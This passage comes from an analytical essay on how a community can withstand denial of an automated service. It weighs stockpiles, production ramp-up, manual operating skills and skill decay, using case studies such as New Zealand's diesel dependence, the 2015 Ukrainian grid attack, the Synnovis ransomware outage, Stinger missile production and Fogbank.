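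| Starting output, as a share of the survival minimum | Years until output suffices | Stock needed, in years of minimum use | Stock needed if output doubles only every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Stocks and regenerative capacity are therefore complements. Even the 5.2-year stock eventually runs out without production, and people need a stock to avoid starving while production grows. If the stock is too small, it can run out before production has grown enough to replace it, and the growth it supported can be wasted. If the town starts at 10 units but has only one year's minimum in store, the stock runs out after about 14 months. Local output is then 23 units a year and needs more than two further years to reach 100.

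The council can choose the mix of stock and production. Raising production from 1 to 10 per cent of the minimum before any denial reduces the stock needed by 3.2 years' worth. Keeping a small farm or workshop going at a loss may cost less than buying and guarding that much food or fuel. Arad and Hillman also argue for producing before an embargo, though the gain here comes from having a larger base to multiply rather than from experience.

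Yearly doubling is a generous assumption. The NASA team chose it as a working figure for the lunar factory. Participants in another workshop of the time, who imagined self-copying mining stations in the asteroid belt, assumed that doubling would take five years. At that rate, starting at 10 per cent of the minimum would require about ten years' stock. Growth also uses up output. If half of each year's product has to be used as seed or to build new machines, the two-year stock in the yearly-doubling case becomes 2.7 years.

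Wear also slows growth. Turyshev's reference settlement would reach its planned size in 9 years if it added 3,000 tonnes of new equipment a year and nothing wore out. With wear, it takes about 13 years. At 1,000 tonnes a year it never reaches that size, because equipment eventually wears out as fast as the settlement adds it.

A hidden input does the most damage during growth. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) warns that a space industry with incomplete closure needs ever larger shipments from Earth as it grows. If the town had only 10 pumps and was trying to reach 100, its 50 stored parts would take it to 60 at most, even if none wore out. The paper instead proposes starting with a simpler system that can't yet copy itself and raising its closure with each generation. The town's workshop could begin by refurbishing pumps, then learn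 to cast housings, and finally to make bearings. The stored parts would then also be a bridging stock, which would have to last until the workshop could make its own.

### Feeding New Zealand without imported fuel

New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but its farms run on imported diesel. Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, calculated how the country could feed itself if fuel imports stopped. They considered a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, but a complete and lasting cutoff by a coercer would affect farmers in much the same way.

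In 2019 the country used 3.7 billion litres of diesel, about 10 million a day. Under rules the government announced in 2022, fuel companies were to hold 21 days' worth, or 213 million litres. (The paper's discussion gives 28 days for this volume, but 28 days is the figure for a larger reserve of 284 million litres that includes a planned government stock.) If the country cut its use by 90 per cent, the 213 million litres would last about seven months.

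Growing food takes much less. The researchers estimated the fuel needed if wheat, potatoes or milk alone had to supply the energy and protein for all 5.1 million people. They multiplied the land required by the diesel that farmers use per hectare, then added fuel for trucking the harvest. The table gives their results for a normal climate and 20-kilometre round trips by truck. It also gives the area of canola, a variety of rapeseed, needed to replace the diesel with biodiesel, including the land needed to fuel the canola farming.

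| | Wheat | Potatoes | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land for the food (hectares) | 117,000 | 84,000 | 642,000 |
| Diesel a year (million litres) | 5.4 | 12.3 | 38.7 |
| Land for canola (hectares) | 4,600 | 10,600 | 33,200 |
| Canola as a share of present grain land | 0.9% | 2.2% | 6.8% |

To feed the same number of people, potatoes need less land than wheat but more than twice the fuel. A hectare of potatoes takes 118 litres of diesel, against 43 for wheat, and the crop needed weighs over six times as much. Longer journeys raise all the totals, and at 100 kilometres a round trip, wheat needs 6.9 million litres and potatoes 21.9 million.

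The 5.4 million litres of diesel needed to grow a year's wheat is what the country ordinarily burns in about 13 hours. The reserve of 213 million litres could grow wheat for 39 years if old fuel were continually replaced with new, but a country without imports can't do that, and Boyd and colleagues note that diesel normally keeps for only 6 to 24 months. In two years the wheat farms would use a twentieth of the reserve, and much of the rest might spoil. Farm vehicles and machinery account for only 8 per cent of the country's diesel use, however, and ambulances, freight and other users would want the fuel long before it spoiled.

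Biodiesel from canola could replace the stored diesel when it runs out. A hectare yields 3.1 tonnes of seed, which gives biodiesel with the energy of about 1,200 litres of ordinary diesel. Growing and trucking the canola uses about 5 per cent of that energy, so fuelling this work takes 5 per cent more land, the extra land needs another 5 per cent of its own area, and so on. The researchers counted only the first addition, but the later ones add just 12 hectares or so in the wheat case. The system therefore comes close to supplying its own energy.

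Materials and equipment are harder to replace than energy. The study assumes that a biodiesel refinery exists. A plant at Rolleston, near Christchurch, already presses about 14 million litres of canola oil a year, more than wheat farming would need in a normal climate, but it produces cooking oil, not fuel. Turning plant oil into biodiesel ordinarily takes methanol and a catalyst such as caustic soda, and the study's fuel and land estimates don't account for either. The estimates also assume ordinary yields, which depend on fertiliser and pesticides. The farms would still need tractors, which New Zealand imports along with most of their parts.

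The country could survive some of these gaps. If a lack of fertiliser halved wheat and canola yields, it would need twice as much land for wheat and twice as much fuel to farm it, from canola fields that produced half as much. The canola area would roughly quadruple to 19,000 hectares, still less than 4 per cent of the grain land. But more land wouldn't help without methanol or working tractors. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a later study of farming in and around cities, accepts that shortages of other industrial inputs might cause famine even if a country had secured its fuel.

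The country would also need a stock of diesel to last until it could refine fuel from canola. Farmers grew only about 710 hectares of canola in 2020, so they would have to expand that area more than sixfold, and the first crop would take a season. If planting the canola and building the refinery took two years, wheat farming would need about 11 million litres of diesel over that period, roughly one day of ordinary national use. Almost any national reserve could supply this if the government set that amount aside for farms from the first day. It is less certain that the country could build a refinery once imports had stopped. Boyd and colleagues leave this question to later research and favour expanding canola growing and refining beforehand, if further analysis supports it.

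They also argue that a refinery might be a better investment than new storage tanks, which could become useless as vehicles switch to electricity. That switch would also reduce demand for biodiesel, but they expect farm machinery to switch late. They have not compared the costs in detail, so their case for the refinery depends mostly on how long it would keep working in a crisis.

### New Zealand's fuel reserves since then

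New Zealand was already losing capacity to make fuel before the study appeared. Its only large biodiesel plant, built in South Auckland by the fuel company Z Energy for $35 million, stopped production in 2020, according to Carbon News' *Industry blames Beehive for plant closure* (2020). The oil refinery at Marsden Point closed in April 2022, although it relied on imported crude and could not have run for long if imports had stopped completely. The government also dropped a bill that would have required suppliers to sell some biofuel.

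When the war in the Middle East disrupted oil supplies in 2026, the New Zealand government bought more diesel. In April it signed a letter of intent with Z Energy for 90 million litres, about nine days of national use, on top of the stocks that companies already had to hold (New Zealand Government, *Additional 90 million litres of diesel coming*, 2026). The diesel went to Marsden Point, where a grant of up to NZ$21.6 million paid to refurbish two old tanks. The tanks were ready by early July, just over three months after the government approved the money (Xinhua, *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks*, 2026).

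The size of the reserve suits a short disruption. *Summary of fuel supply disruption scenario analysis*, by MBIE, the ministry responsible for energy, considers the loss of one or two tanker cargoes. Its worst case is the loss of two diesel cargoes within 20 days, with a 1 per cent probability in a month. A diesel cargo is 45 to 50 million litres, so the new reserve would replace nearly all of both cargoes, but it would not last long if every cargo stopped.

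In May the New Zealand government revised its Fuel Response Plan, whose last phase covers the loss of a large share of supply for many months. Emergency services, hospitals and utilities would then get as much fuel as they needed. Food and freight businesses would also have uncapped access but would have to follow fuel-saving plans, and drivers would face limits at the pump. According to Boyd and colleagues, a 2020 national plan had apparently left farm machinery off its list of critical users. But priority rules only divide up the available fuel. The New Zealand Government's *Flexibility, adaptability key to Fuel Response Plan* (2026) lists three measures to secure supply, none of which produces fuel in New Zealand: matching Australia's fuel standards so that more imports qualify, refurbishing storage, and buying diesel.

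In October the New Zealand government extended the diesel agreement to 1 August 2027. Z Energy owns the diesel, and the government decides when to release it (New Zealand Government, *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security*, 2026). If nobody has needed it by the end of the contract, it will pass gradually into the company's ordinary stocks by November 2027.

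## Manual operating skills

A town with stocks of diesel and spare parts can still go without water if nobody knows how to run the waterworks. If the council has let its crew go, it would need to find people who can dose the chlorine, start the pumps in the right order and notice when a filter is about to clog.

Manual operating skills can be regenerative capacity. Unlike a stock of diesel, which is used up as it burns, a person's skill at running pumps improves with practice and fades without it. Teaching also passes the skill on without reducing the teacher's own. If every operator could train one more person a year, two operators would become 32 in four years.

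The crew's skill also begins to fade when the automatic service takes over, perhaps ten years before the denial starts and the council's diesel begins to run down. An operator that provides a perfect service for those ten years gains leverage every year without doing anything hostile. The denial then forces people back to manual work, which stops the decline if anyone in town can still do the work.

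Preserving a skill takes fewer people than using it around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post continuously takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness. A council with two retired operators still has the skill but too few people to run the plant every night.

### Ukraine's power distributors, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian companies that distribute electricity to homes and businesses to cut off power, and the companies had to restore it by hand. The attackers had stolen staff passwords and had probably been inside the networks for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and the SANS Institute, a security training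 firm.

At about 3:30 p.m., operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect power lines at a substation. The attackers hit all three companies within about half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number of substations at over 50. E-ISAC counts at least 27 but suspects that this is too low, and it lists 30 at the company Kyivoblenergo alone.

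The attackers also tried to stop the companies from switching the power back on. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reported that they changed passwords so that operators couldn't log back in. They overwrote the software in the small converters that relay commands from the control room to the substations, so operators couldn't have closed the breakers even from a working control room. They used a program called KillDisk to wipe computers, and had scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

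The companies sent crews in trucks to find the open breakers and close them. They could do this because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, according to E&E News. Power was back within about six hours, and within three at Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations.

Remote control took much longer to recover. Two months after the attack, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert, described all three companies as still running under constraints. Idaho National Laboratory adds that they were still operating the substations by hand. Customers had electricity throughout, but someone had to drive to a breaker whenever it needed switching. Sobczak and Behr report that the hardest-hit companies stayed in manual mode for months because they couldn't trust their networks. Normal operation also had an easily overlooked dependence on the ruined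 converters, and E-ISAC advised other utilities to consider how many spares they would need.

American views on manual operation were mixed. Tom Fanning, who ran the power company Southern Co., said the industry could fall back on it because it "used to do it". Marty Edwards, a US government specialist in industrial control systems, pointed out that this is easier for a utility with staff in one small region than for one spread across several states. A group of security experts wanted to put people and non-programmable controls back into the most important substations. One of them remembered a man who slept at his substation and would change a setting when asked. Cris Thomas, a strategist at a security firm, said that pursuing a manual mode at the expense of cyberdefence would be a step backward. That is a fair point about hackers, but cyberdefence does not protect a town from an operator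 who already has legitimate access.

The six-hour recovery depended on several things that the town might lack. The attackers left the power stations and the high-voltage lines alone, so the crews only had to reconnect a supply that was still there. Nobody stopped their trucks. The companies that employed the crews also owned the substations, whereas the town's operator owns the substation and could lock the gate. The crews were probably well practised, because power cuts were common in Ukraine. Highs that day were above 10°C in much of the country, unusually mild for December, so a few hours without power put fewer lives at risk.

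The attackers also made no known demand of the companies. One Ukrainian security specialist thought the attack was a warning or a test of tools. The attack therefore shows that people can restore a service by hand, but not how long they could keep it running against a coercer who was still trying to stop them.

### London's blood tests, June to September 2024

Restoring power in Ukraine took a few physical actions at each of several dozen sites. Manual fallback is much harder for a medical laboratory because it repeats its work thousands of times a day.

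On 3 June 2024, criminals used ransomware to attack Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) describes Synnovis as a joint venture between two hospital trusts and SYNLAB, a laboratory company. *Pathology in Practice* reports that the attack affected almost all of the laboratory's computers, disrupting functions from the identification of incoming samples by analysers to the delivery of results.

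Staff logged samples by hand, typed in the results and read them out over the telephone. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that they received about 8,000 samples in a week and processed about 3,000. Thousands of samples were set to go to waste. Family doctors and community services had been ordering up to 10,000 blood tests a day, and a south London doctor quoted in Fortune (2024) said the new limit was around 400. The weekly figures below come from NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024).

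| Week in 2024 | Testing capacity, share of normal | Operations postponed | Hospital appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | 10% | 814 | 900 |
| 10–16 June | 30% | 383 | 1,301 |
| 17–23 June | 45% | 205 | 1,300 |
| 24–30 June | 54% | 136 | 1,517 |
| 8–14 July | 54% | 71 | 1,028 |
| 22–28 July | 67% | 52 | 1,074 |
| 5–11 August | 85% | 13 | 53 |
| 12–18 August | 100% | 3 | 29 |

Over the first ten weeks, the area lost about four and a half weeks' worth of normal testing. Manual work accounts for only part of the testing that continued, because other laboratories took some of the tests and engineers restored the computers in stages. The first week's 10 per cent is probably the closest to what the staff could do without their systems. They presumably still knew how to test blood, but there were far too few of them to do the machines' work by hand.

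The hospitals used their limited capacity where it mattered most, reserving half of it in the first week for patients at the two main trusts. Emergency departments stayed open throughout. By the end of June, the number of postponed operations had fallen by 83 per cent, although testing was at only 54 per cent of normal. Routine appointments took longer to recover, with more than a thousand postponed in most weeks until late July. A town running its waterworks by hand would likewise have to decide in advance who gets water first.

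The trusts could also no longer cross-match blood for transfusion, which means testing it against the patient's own. They gave type O instead, because it is safe for everyone, and this contributed to a national shortage, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. On 25 July the country had 1.6 days' supply of O negative left, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NHS calls national blood shortage amber alert* (2024). NHS Blood and Transplant also blamed unfilled appointments at donor centres. It asked hospitals to keep type O for essential cases, and its *Donors urged to ‘keep up the momentum’ to help sustain blood stocks* reports that demand for type O fell by 5 per cent. The alert was still in force when the laboratories regained their transfusion systems in the autumn.

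Cruder methods can therefore use up a stock faster. A waterworks crew without working instruments might add extra chlorine to be safe and empty the store sooner than the council had planned. The run-out time of any stock that supports manual work should be based on the manual rate of use. A bigger blood reserve couldn't have solved the hospitals' problem, because donated red cells keep for only 35 days. The lasting reserve is the population of willing donors, and the service added 1,000 appointments a week to draw on it.

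The two main trusts postponed a total of 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 operations. They got through the summer with a lot of outside help, including from other trusts that took 191 donated organs, and the town can't count on that kind of help.

### How fast skills fade

The staff in Ukraine and London had not spent years away from the work. The largest summary of how skills decline without practice is *Factors that influence skill decay and retention*, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues. It combined 189 results from 53 publications in which people learned a task, stopped practising and took a later test. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does worse than about 92 per cent of people did straight after training. People retained physical skills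 better than mental ones. But many of the people in these studies had only just learned the task, and someone with twenty years at a waterworks would probably retain more.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they are experts who hand most of their work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still steer the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

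Physical control skills can also fade. *Flying the needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Neither study followed the same pilots over time, so the two studies show which skills are weak but not how fast they fade.

Operators at the waterworks will probably lose the ability to diagnose faults before they lose the ability to operate the equipment. A former operator may still be able to open a valve years after forgetting how to work out why the water has turned cloudy. A crew could therefore do well in a drill that only involves opening valves, even as it loses the more important skill. The council would learn more from a drill that includes an unexplained fault.

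The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel for growths that may turn cancerous. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that points out likely growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or very large.

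If the tool caused the drop, a valuable skill lost a fifth of its effect in three months, even though the doctors still did nearly half their examinations unaided. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have caused the drop. The centres did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The doctors might also have regained their old rate within weeks of losing the tool. For a town facing a long denial, whether they would recover matters more than how they would do on the first day.

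### A model of skill and delegation

A theoretical attempt to connect loss with recovery came from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. Let H be people's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D the share of the work they delegate to AI. Skill then changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term represents learning. It grows with the share of work people still do themselves, 1 − D, and slows as they approach full competence. It also grows with H, because people learn from what they and their colleagues already know. ε, which the paper sets at 0.01, represents what people could still learn from schools or training if nobody had the skill. The second term represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

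Regrowth nearly stops close to H = 0 because the first term multiplies everything by H + ε. Suppose the AI disappears, so that D is 0, and let α be 0.05, as in the paper. Skill then grows by only 0.0005 per unit of time if it starts from nothing, but about 25 times as fast once it reaches one half. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to get from a starting skill H₀ back to one half:

t = 1/(α(1 + ε)) × ln[(0.5 + ε)(1 − H₀)/(0.5(H₀ + ε))].

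| Skill when the AI disappears | Units of time until skill reaches one half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92 |
| 1% | 78 |
| 10% | 42 |
| 30% | 17 |

Most of the wait from zero is spent on the first small gains, so a little remaining skill saves a lot of time. Two people who partly remember how to run the waterworks could save the town more time than any later addition to the crew. Raising ε also shortens this early stage. At ε = 0.25, the wait from a skill of 1 per cent falls from 78 units to 28. For the town, ε would include manuals, old control diagrams and a college that teaches water treatment. Any of these could be a hidden input, as the manuals would be if the only copies were on the operator's website.

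Park and colleagues describe the loss as practically irreversible, a stronger claim than their equation supports. In their supplement, skill takes about 2,000 units of time to recover from zero to one half, but the equation gives 92. The larger figure equals 1/(αε), so they may have left out the way learning speeds up as skill returns. They also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. At the same learning rate, that would be true only if a unit lasted more than a year, and they never specify its length. If a unit were a week, recovery to one half would take less than two years, which a large enough bridging stock could cover.

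The equation also shows how much practice a skill needs. If people delegate a constant share of the work, and ε is small enough to ignore, skill settles at

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D),

or near zero if this comes out negative. Suppose people forget a tenth as fast as they learn. Doing a fifth of the work by hand then keeps skill at about 60 per cent. Doing a tenth of it keeps only about 10 per cent, or 15 with ε included. Halving the practice can therefore destroy most of the skill, and a council that trims its drills to save money might not notice until it needs them.

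In simulations by Park and colleagues, people choose how much to delegate to AI, and they delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their co-workers do the same. The simulations follow 100 people for 200 steps, with AI at 90 per cent of full human competence. On a scale where 1 is full competence, skill ends at 0.16 with no practice rule, at 0.31 if people must do 20 per cent of their tasks unaided, and at 0.53 if they must do 40 per cent. Park and colleagues say the 20 per cent rule preserves 92 per cent more skill, which is correct relative to 0.16. But 0.31 is less than a third of full competence, so the result does not support their statement elsewhere that such a rule preserves most skill.

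AI failures have a similar effect in the simulations because they force people to practise. Skill ends at 0.13 with an AI that never fails and at 0.35 with one that fails a quarter of the time. A town could get the same benefit at less risk by switching the software off on days it chooses.

All these numbers rest on very little data. To find the speed of forgetting, Park and colleagues took one measured decline in each of four fields and chose the β that reproduces it. One unknown can always match one number, so the fit tests nothing. The measurements don't suit the purpose very well either:

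- The colonoscopy figure is the 21 per cent relative drop over 12 weeks. The calculation treats the doctors as if they had stopped practising altogether, although they did almost half their examinations without AI.
- Students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than others on a later exam. They were still learning the material, so they may never have acquired the skill that the model counts as forgotten.
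- Satnav use over three years correlated with worse spatial memory (r = −0.68). The paper turns this into a 30 per cent loss, but a correlation doesn't show how large a loss is.
- For pilots, the paper treats a 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill. A slight loss could have the same result if many pilots had only just been good enough to pass. The source it cites, by Casner and Schooler, is a study of what pilots think about while automation flies the aircraft.

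Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. With three constants, the model accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation. But many other things changed in schools over those two decades, and teenagers' exam results are a poor guide to how experienced workers lose a skill. They accept that the data can't establish a cause. Their most striking prediction, which they call a hypothesis, is that skill collapses abruptly once AI passes about 85 per cent of human competence.

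The model's general finding that unused skills fade is believable, since experiments on skill decay show the same. But the council shouldn't base its rota on the model. It could instead measure how its own crews' skills fade, by having them run the plant by hand after one, three and twelve months without practice and recording how long they take and what they get wrong.

### How many practitioners keep a skill alive

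Park and colleagues' H is an average and doesn't depend on how many people hold the skill. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and cultural evolution* that numbers matter a great deal. In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them do worse than their teacher, by a typical amount c. Their results also vary by an amount s, and an occasional learner does better, by luck or by a useful mistake, and becomes the next teacher. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

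−c + s(0.577 + ln N).

A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. Skill therefore remains stable or improves only if the number of learners, N, is at least exp(c/s − 0.577), where c is the size of copying errors and s is the variation among learners. Five learners are enough if c is twice s, but the group needs 84 if c is five times s and nearly 1,700 if it is eight times s. Because difficult skills have larger copying errors, a small group can slowly lose them while keeping its simple ones.

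Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Europeans found about 4,000 people there with much simpler tools than those on the mainland. Archaeological finds show that earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, and that both practices had since disappeared. Henrich argues that the island lost its harder skills because it had too few people to keep them going.

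Critics reject both the case and the assumptions. Dwight Read's *Tasmanian knowledge and skill* (2006) argues that the islanders' simple tools suited the food available to them, so they may have had little use for the ones they gave up. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) points out that people in many small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best practitioner, and finds that studies of hunter-gatherers often show no link between population and the complexity of tools. Some evidence supports Henrich. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten societies in Oceania and found more kinds of fishing tool where populations were larger. In a laboratory game that Derex and colleagues (2013) ran with groups of 2 to 16 people, larger groups lost less of what they had learned.

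The disagreement affects what the council should pay for. If learners copy the best of many practitioners, the town gains by joining its crew with those of other towns, so that apprentices can learn from the best operator in the region. If they learn only from whoever trains them, extra practitioners elsewhere do little good, and the skill's survival depends on the quality of teaching. Reducing copying errors helps in both cases, and a town can use printed procedures, filmed demonstrations and regular tests, which the Tasmanians lacked. These should greatly reduce the number of people needed to maintain a skill. But nobody seems to have measured c and s for a trade like water treatment, so the council can't use the model to calculate how large the crew should be.

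Everyone in a very small crew may also leave long before gradual copying errors become a danger. Suppose each crew member has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year and training a replacement takes two years. The chance that the whole crew leaves within those two years is about 3.6 per cent for a crew of two and about 0.02 per cent for a crew of five, if their decisions are independent. Often they are not, because people hired together tend to retire together, and factories have lost know-how in this way between production runs. The town's operator could also offer all five better-paid jobs.

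## Production kept running without automation

Even if all five operators turned down the better-paid jobs, they would still need working pumps, a chlorine supplier and enough colleagues to cover the nights. All of these can disappear while an automatic service does the work. A town that wants to keep an older production method can close the old plant and preserve it, pay to keep it ready, or run it all the time for a small share of total output.

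| | Closed and preserved | Kept ready | Running at a small share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Decay unnoticed, or the owner scraps them | Staff test and repair them | Staff find faults in daily use |
| Suppliers | Lose the business and move on | Move on unless someone pays them too | Have small but regular orders |
| Staff | Retire or take other jobs | Stay while someone pays them | Stay and train recruits |
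| Know-how | Survives in documents and memories | Drills preserve part of it | Customers soon notice if it slips |
| Main cost | A slow and uncertain restart | Wages and upkeep without sales | A higher cost for each unit |

Keeping a plant ready is not always cheaper than running it. Suppose the operator also runs an automatic bakery, which supplies the town with 20,000 loaves a day at €1 each, and a hand bakery could make them for €2 each. If the hand bakery makes 5 per cent of the bread, the extra cost is €1,000 a day, or about €365,000 a year. Paying ten bakers €36,500 a year each to stand by would cost the same, before upkeep of the ovens, and would produce no bread.

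The running bakery is still far too small to feed the town alone. If people could manage on half their usual bread, the bakery would at first supply only a tenth of that reduced need. Even if it doubled its output every month, the town would need a stockpile equal to about two months of the reduced need to cover the shortfall until the bakery caught up.

### Restarting the Stinger line

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The United States had sent 1,400 of them to Ukraine by late April 2022, according to Stone (2022), and nearly 2,000 by June 2023, according to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023). They all came from existing stocks, and the Pentagon had not ordered new ones for about 18 years.

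Stone reports that the Stinger missile line closed in December 2020, that the manufacturer, Raytheon, won a contract for more missiles in July 2021, mainly for foreign governments, and that its Arizona factory was producing at a low rate in the spring of 2022. The head of Raytheon therefore overstated the gap in saying the Stinger had been "out of production for 20 years". The line was closer to running at a low level than to being closed, but it still could not expand quickly.

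On 25 May 2022 the US Army ordered Stinger missiles worth up to $624.6 million (Ames, 2022, *Army Awards Contracts to Accelerate Javelin and Stinger Production*). The order was for 1,300 missiles, according to Raytheon (2022). In June 2023 the company expected to need about 30 months before production started, mostly to set up the factory and train its staff. It brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff, took old test equipment out of warehouses and worked from blueprints drawn up during the Carter administration. Workers had to fit each nose cone by hand, as they had four decades earlier. Automating production would have meant redesigning the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, and recertifying the weapon.

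Selinger, in *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*, describes a redesign of the seeker's infrared and ultraviolet detector, one part of which was no longer made. The factory would use up its remaining old detectors in the meantime, and the Army expected missiles with the new one from 2026. GAO's *Ukraine*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's auditors, found similar problems in weapons programmes it does not name. In one, an important supplier had left the defence market for commercial customers, so the programme bought a licence to redesign the part and meanwhile salvaged old ones from retired vehicles.

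The U.S. Army planned to raise Stinger production from 40 a month to 60 by 2025. Even if foreign customers received none, replacing 2,000 missiles would take more than four years at 40 a month and nearly three at 60. The Army reports that an ammunition plant at McAlester, Oklahoma, refurbished nearly 1,900 Stingers previously judged unserviceable. This added usable missiles without a new production line, but it can continue only while there are old missiles worth repairing.

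Expansion was still under way four years after the order. In July 2026 Raytheon's parent company, RTX, announced a plan to double output, with guidance sections from Germany and final assembly in the Netherlands (RTX, 2026).

Raytheon had kept the blueprints, but new staff still needed people who had built the missile to teach them. Blueprints are also little help if they specify a circuit that nobody sells. Low-rate production seems to have preserved a factory and some staff, but not the suppliers or the capacity to train many people at once.

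Artillery shell production is better evidence for keeping a line running. GAO calculated that at 2022 rates, about 14,000 a month, the United States would need nearly 12 years to make 2 million standard 155 mm shells. By March 2026 output had more than doubled to about 36,000 a month, according to Vandiver (2026). None of the increase came from a new $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, which had not made any shells that met the Army's specifications. But the Army's goal was 100,000 a month by October 2025, and Breaking Defense (2026) attributes only 30,000 of that to Mesquite, so output would have been about a third short even if the plant had worked as planned.

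### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. Production ended in the 1990s, and Y-12 dismantled the facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, needed Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

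The NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan to open a new facility by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Staff would practise in the pilot plant while they waited, and the laboratories would develop a substitute that was easier to make.

The new facility was Y-12's first for manufacturing in 30 years. It opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the delay halved the time for relearning. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the agency moved its funding to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004 and showed that certain techniques strongly affected quality, but staff did less of it than planned. The agency had dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again and the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests.

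In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing the substitute, and $24 million to keeping Pantex, the assembly plant in Texas, on stand-by for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

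The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains part of the difficulty, drawing on a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new material was purer than the old. But the warhead needed one of the old impurities, so they had to change the process to put it back. The records evidently did not identify the impurity as an ingredient. The retired workers might not have known about it either, since people rarely write down or teach details that seem unimportant.

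The NNSA denies that it forgot the recipe for Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blames its difficulties on losing the plant and experienced staff, and says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the original. This is compatible with most of what GAO found, because the agency could have had a written process and still been unable to make usable material from it.

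Records can also be too hard to search. Los Alamos National Laboratory has to restart production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, using an archive from Rocky Flats, a closed plant in Colorado. One employee travelled there to scan some of the technical reports but had to leave most of the archive behind. The laboratory revived the effort to move the archive in 2019, and by the time it wrote its account, staff could quickly open about a quarter of the reports electronically.

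For the waterworks, the council could give the manual to someone who has never run the plant and watch where they get stuck. It could also keep samples of the chemicals that worked, with their test results, because a new supplier's product could meet the written specification and still behave differently. Both checks are much easier while the old crew is there to explain what went wrong.

### A vaccine factory held in reserve

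The United States tried the intermediate option with vaccines. In 2012 its health department signed a contract worth about $163 million with Emergent BioSolutions to expand a factory in Baltimore and keep it available for emergencies. When Covid-19 arrived, the department placed a further $628 million order, mostly to reserve capacity there and at the company's other sites. The factory began making the active ingredients of the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines.

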